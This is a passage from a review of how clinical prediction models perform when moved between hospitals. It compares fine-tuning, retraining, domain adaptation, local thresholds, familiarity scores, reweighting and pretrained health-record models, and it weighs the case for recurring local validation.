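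The share of deaths that a model missed also differed between minority patients and others, by a median of nine percentage points. Some of this gap is probably noise, because one hospital had only 74 minority patients and the median is of absolute differences, so random differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. Still, a model's average performance at a new hospital is a poor guide to its performance for each group there.

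In the same study, the size of the shift between two hospitals correlated only weakly with the change in the model's performance, so a hospital can't rely on the overall distance between two datasets to predict how a model will do.

Some models fail completely when moved to a new site. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes a model of systolic blood pressure that explained about 25% of the variation between patients in MIMIC-III. In eICU, a version that used only the 16 features available in both databases had an R² of −0.115, which means that predicting the eICU average for every patient would have produced smaller errors.

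### Which adaptation works with how much data?

A hospital with outcomes for some of its own patients can do more than accept or reject a model. Tranchellini and colleagues compared five ways of using such data:

| Strategy | What the developers do | What they need from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Update only the network's last layers | The model |
| Retraining | Start from the source model and update every layer | The model |
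| Domain adaptation | Train on both sites' records and penalise differences between their internal features | Patient records |
| Pooling | Train one model on both sites' records | Patient records |
| Local training | Train a new model on the target's records | Nothing |

Domain adaptation minimises

source loss + target loss + λ × mismatch,

where the mismatch measures how far apart the two sites' records are inside the network. One version compares how the internal features vary together, and the other compares their distributions more generally. A larger λ pushes the network harder to make the two sites look alike.

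With up to 8,000 stays from the target site, retraining did best on average and pooling came second. With 8,000 to 32,000 stays, domain adaptation did best. With more than 32,000, pooling had the highest AUROC and local training did best on a precision–recall measure. Fine-tuning, the usual choice in sepsis research, did consistently worse than the best methods.

Differences in how sites record data could explain the weakness of fine-tuning, though the study didn't test this. The early layers of a network combine the raw measurements, and fine-tuning changes only the last layers. If the early layers were trained on band neutrophils recorded on one scale, changing the last layers can't fully correct for a different scale.

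The amount of local data needed to train a better model than an unchanged one from another site varied. With about 1,200 stays from HiRID, a local convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.567, well below the 0.676 and 0.689 of the two American models. With about 5,000 stays from MIMIC-IV or eICU, a local network was already slightly better than the HiRID model. A new hospital might need months or years to collect that many stays, so even a mediocre model from elsewhere can be useful in the meantime.

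The exact ranking of strategies is less certain. Each average combines only 12 results, from four moves and three types of network, and the researchers used the same random seed throughout. HiRID has too few stays for the largest category, so results for that category come only from moving Swiss models to America. The researchers also measured how well the models ranked patients by risk, not how well they were calibrated, and warn that a pooled model could overestimate risk at one hospital and underestimate it at another.

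The study does not separate covariate shift from outcome shift. It measured differences in the features and treated the prediction task as the same at every site. But retraining on the target site's outcomes can correct for changed risks as well as a changed mix of patients, so its success can't show which one made the model perform worse. The previous section's methods for dividing a rise in loss could have been applied to the same records.

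Some outcome shift may have occurred even though every site used the same definition of sepsis, because that definition required at least three days of continuous antibiotics. If doctors in Bern stop antibiotics sooner than doctors in Boston, fewer of their patients will count as having sepsis, even if the patients are equally ill.

### When a new threshold is enough

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, tested a simpler adaptation on a model that screens emergency patients for COVID-19. They trained a small neural network on vital signs and blood tests at each of four English hospital trusts, and set its alert threshold to catch 85% of cases. They then tested each network at the other three trusts unchanged, with a threshold chosen on local patients, and after further training on local patients. The further training updated the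 whole network, which Tranchellini and colleagues would call retraining. Except in the last row, each figure below is an average over the models from other trusts.

| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, unchanged | 76% | 67% | 71% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, local threshold | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, retrained | 81% | 80% | 86% | 86% |
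| AUROC, unchanged or with local threshold | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, retrained | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, trained locally | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |

The unchanged models ranked patients nearly as well as the retrained ones, but in Portsmouth they missed a third of cases instead of the intended 15%. Setting the threshold locally recovered most of the lost sensitivity. This requires only the model's outputs and some local patients with known results, so a hospital can do it even when the vendor keeps the model secret. It usually causes more false alarms, because a new threshold doesn't improve the ranking.

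Yang and colleagues may have made the moves between trusts easier by rescaling each trust's test data using that trust's own averages and standard deviations. This removes any constant offset or difference in units, so the calcium values in Wakayama, for example, would not have been a problem. But it also removes real differences, so if one trust's patients have more inflammation on average, the model may underestimate how many of them are infected.

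The researchers judged all the methods clinically effective because at least 95.9% of the patients they cleared did not have COVID-19. That figure depends heavily on how common the disease is. In Birmingham's test group, clearing every patient without a model would have given 95.6%.

Training a model on pooled records from all four trusts did not help. The pooled model had a lower AUROC than the unchanged models at three trusts and about the same in Birmingham. The researchers rescaled its training data as a single group but rescaled each trust's test data separately, which may have put the pooled model at a disadvantage.

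### Splitting an external site into familiar and unfamiliar patients

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose finding where a model fails at a new hospital by separating patients who resemble the training data from those who don't. They measure resemblance with an autoencoder's reconstruction error, the same kind of score that researchers in Wakayama used to reject unfamiliar records. Developers can share the trained autoencoder without sharing patient records.

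The interpretation of a test at an outside hospital depends on where the model will be used. If the model will stay at the hospitals that built it, the test mainly checks whether the results are reproducible, so the researchers weight the outside patients to resemble the original ones. If the outside hospital will use the model, its performance on every patient there matters, including those unlike the original patients.

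One study used data on 10,693 patients at five Dutch heart centres who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. About 3.3% died within 30 days. The researchers trained a logistic regression on four centres, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each centre. They measured error with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. A hospital's overall Brier score is the average of the scores for its patient groups, weighted by group size.

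At four of the five centres, the score was worse than in internal validation. Weighting reduced or eliminated the gap at three of them, which suggests that the model still worked for patients like those it was trained on, but the gap persisted at Hospital 5. At every centre, the score was clearly worse for unfamiliar patients than for familiar ones. Unfamiliar patients made up a substantial share of patients at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, so the researchers recommend adapting the model there. At Hospitals 2 and 3, they would keep the model and withhold predictions for the few unfamiliar patients.

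The Brier score is a risky basis for these recommendations because, like any average squared error, it can rise even if every predicted risk is right. Unfamiliar patients are often unusually ill, so a worse score for them doesn't prove that the model predicts their risk poorly. Comparing predicted with observed deaths in each group would be a better test, but only about 45 to 80 people died at each centre.

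Hospital 5 also looks unusual in ways that might partly reflect how its doctors operate or grade symptoms, rather than its patients' health. Surgeons there went in through the artery in the thigh in 56% of procedures, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere, and recorded class 3 heart failure symptoms in 34% of patients, compared with 65% at Hospital 4. An autoencoder would flag such records as unfamiliar without identifying the cause.

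### Estimating performance when only some patients are tested

The methods so far need outcomes from the new hospital. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Annie Ulichney and Amanda Coston try to estimate a model's average loss there before any outcomes arrive, using a source hospital that knows the outcome only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. Each tested source patient gets the weight

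[q(x) / p(x)] × [1 / probability of being tested at the source].

The first factor is the ordinary importance weight. The second makes up for similar patients who were never tested.

In the two-group example from the previous section, low-risk patients make up 80% of the source and 50% of the target. If the source tests everyone in the high-risk group but only half of the low-risk group, a tested low-risk patient gets a weight of (0.5/0.8) × 2 = 1.25, and a high-risk patient gets (0.5/0.2) × 1 = 2.5. Each group then has half the total weight, and the weighted average loss is 0.144, which is correct if the risks in each group are the same at both hospitals.

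Weights like these can be very large for patients who are rare or seldom tested. The full method therefore predicts the model's loss for each patient at the new hospital from their features, then uses the weighted source records only to correct errors in those predictions.

The researchers tested the combined method, which corrects for both patient mix and missing outcomes, on real patient features from eICU. They simulated the outcomes and testing so they knew the true loss. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its loss at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. The combined method had the least bias. Correcting only for patient mix or only for missing outcomes gave misleading estimates, though at some hospitals one of these simpler methods had a total error similar to the combined method's because its estimates varied less.

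They then applied the method to four real outcomes that depend on laboratory tests, such as high troponin, a sign of heart damage. For two of the outcomes, the expected loss changed considerably between hospitals. Nobody knows the true loss for untested patients, so these results can't confirm which estimate was right.

All of this assumes that P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals and that doctors choose whom to test using only recorded features. In simulations that broke either assumption, every method became biased. In the two-group example, if the high-risk group's true risk is 60% at the target instead of 40%, the real loss is 0.164, but the estimate stays at 0.144.

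### Do models pretrained on health records transfer better?

Most of the models above were trained directly on outcomes. A pretrained model first learns patterns in large numbers of health records, typically by predicting the next event in each patient's history. It can then summarise a new patient's record as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A hospital needs only a small additional model to predict an outcome from the embedding.

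*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (2024) took a model trained on 2.57 million patients at Stanford and adapted it to a children's hospital in Toronto and to MIMIC-IV. Across eight prediction tasks, the Stanford model matched gradient boosting trained on all the local data, and did 13% better when few local outcomes were available.

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, using 122,251 intensive-care hospitalisations from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV. Experts had already mapped all three datasets to a common format. The models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict 12 later events, including death, mechanical ventilation and dangerously high potassium.

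| Model | Average AUROC at its own site | Average AUROC at another site | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 |
| LightGBM (gradient boosting) | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 |
| Pretrained model | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 |

The pretrained model lost only about a third as much as the others, but the paper's description suggests that the comparison was uneven. For each hospital, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the embeddings using that hospital's own training data. If they also did this when they moved a pretrained model, that model was fitted to local outcomes, while the moved LightGBM model was not. The loss of 0.025 would then measure how well the embeddings transfer, not how well a finished prediction model does. A fairer test would give both models the same number of local outcomes.

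Training the model on all three sites' records together raised its average AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.816. Burkhart and colleagues also tried federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and a central server repeatedly averages the copies. This avoids sharing records, and five to ten rounds gave most of the benefit. But the federated model was no better overall than one trained on a hospital's complete local data. Models from other sites helped mainly when a hospital had fewer than about 3,000 local training examples, though this threshold varied.

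*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports a similar pattern. A model pretrained on several intensive-care databases and then fine-tuned on a different one predicted deaths better than models trained only on the new data, particularly when there were fewer than 5,000 records. These results conflict with *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026), which states that the advantage of pretraining shrinks when outcomes are scarce. Zheng is summarising benchmarks that include question answering, so the direct comparisons deserve more weight when judging how well record models move between hospitals.

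The gains were smaller when a model moved to a different language and health system. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, used the Stanford model's embeddings to predict how long patients would stay in a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Models trained on the embeddings explained 70.5% of the variation in the logarithm of length of stay, compared with 68.5% for models that counted each patient's medical codes. For rehabilitation and cancer patients, the count-based models did slightly better.

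Much of the overall accuracy comes from knowing the patient's department, since rehabilitation patients stay far longer than surgical ones. A model with only age, sex, department and recent admissions explained about 50% of the variation in length of stay. Within departments, the best results ranged from 17.5% in oncology to about 60% in general medicine.

Mismatched codes were a major obstacle. The Stanford model accepts only 26,249 codes, so the researchers replaced other Italian codes with equivalent or broader ones where they could. They matched 98% of diagnoses but only 69% of laboratory measurements and 36% of drugs. The simple counts used only the matched codes, so a local model using every Italian code might have beaten the embeddings. Nicora and colleagues consider the typical error of three days too large for clinical use.

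The Italian and American studies both needed a common data format before the model could work at all. Pretraining may reduce the number of outcomes a hospital has to collect, but someone still has to find out what each local code means.

### The case for recurring local validation

In 2023 Youssef and colleagues proposed replacing external validation with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards, rather than treating a good result at another hospital as sufficient evidence.

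The studies in this section give the proposal considerable support. In Singh and colleagues' study, the same kind of model improved at some hospitals and got much worse at others, and the size of the shift barely predicted which hospitals would see a decline. Another trust's results would not have shown that an unchanged COVID-19 model would miss a third of Portsmouth's cases. Local tests also measure performance with the hospital's own equipment, definitions and alert threshold.

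Small numbers of cases are the main obstacle. Bedfordshire's test group had 29 patients with COVID-19, and the 95% interval for the retrained models' sensitivity ran from 60% to 100%. To measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 50 cases. An intensive-care unit with 200 admissions a year, of whom 5% develop sepsis, would take five years to see that many, and its equipment or treatments might change in the meantime. Swaminathan and colleagues raised a related objection, that validating a sepsis model separately at every American hospital with an intensive-care unit is impractical.

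Using the model can also distort later tests of it. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and this prevents sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm. A more useful model may therefore look worse in a simple comparison of alerts with outcomes. Ulichney and Coston point out more generally that decisions based on a model change the data that researchers later collect. Running the model silently before staff see its alerts avoids this problem in the first test, but not in tests repeated after staff start seeing the alerts.

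Hospitals still need external validation because they have to choose a model before they have local results, and tests at many other hospitals are their best evidence of how much performance varies. Small hospitals could pool their results with others that use the same equipment and definitions. They can also check units, codes and the number of alerts within days, without waiting for outcomes.
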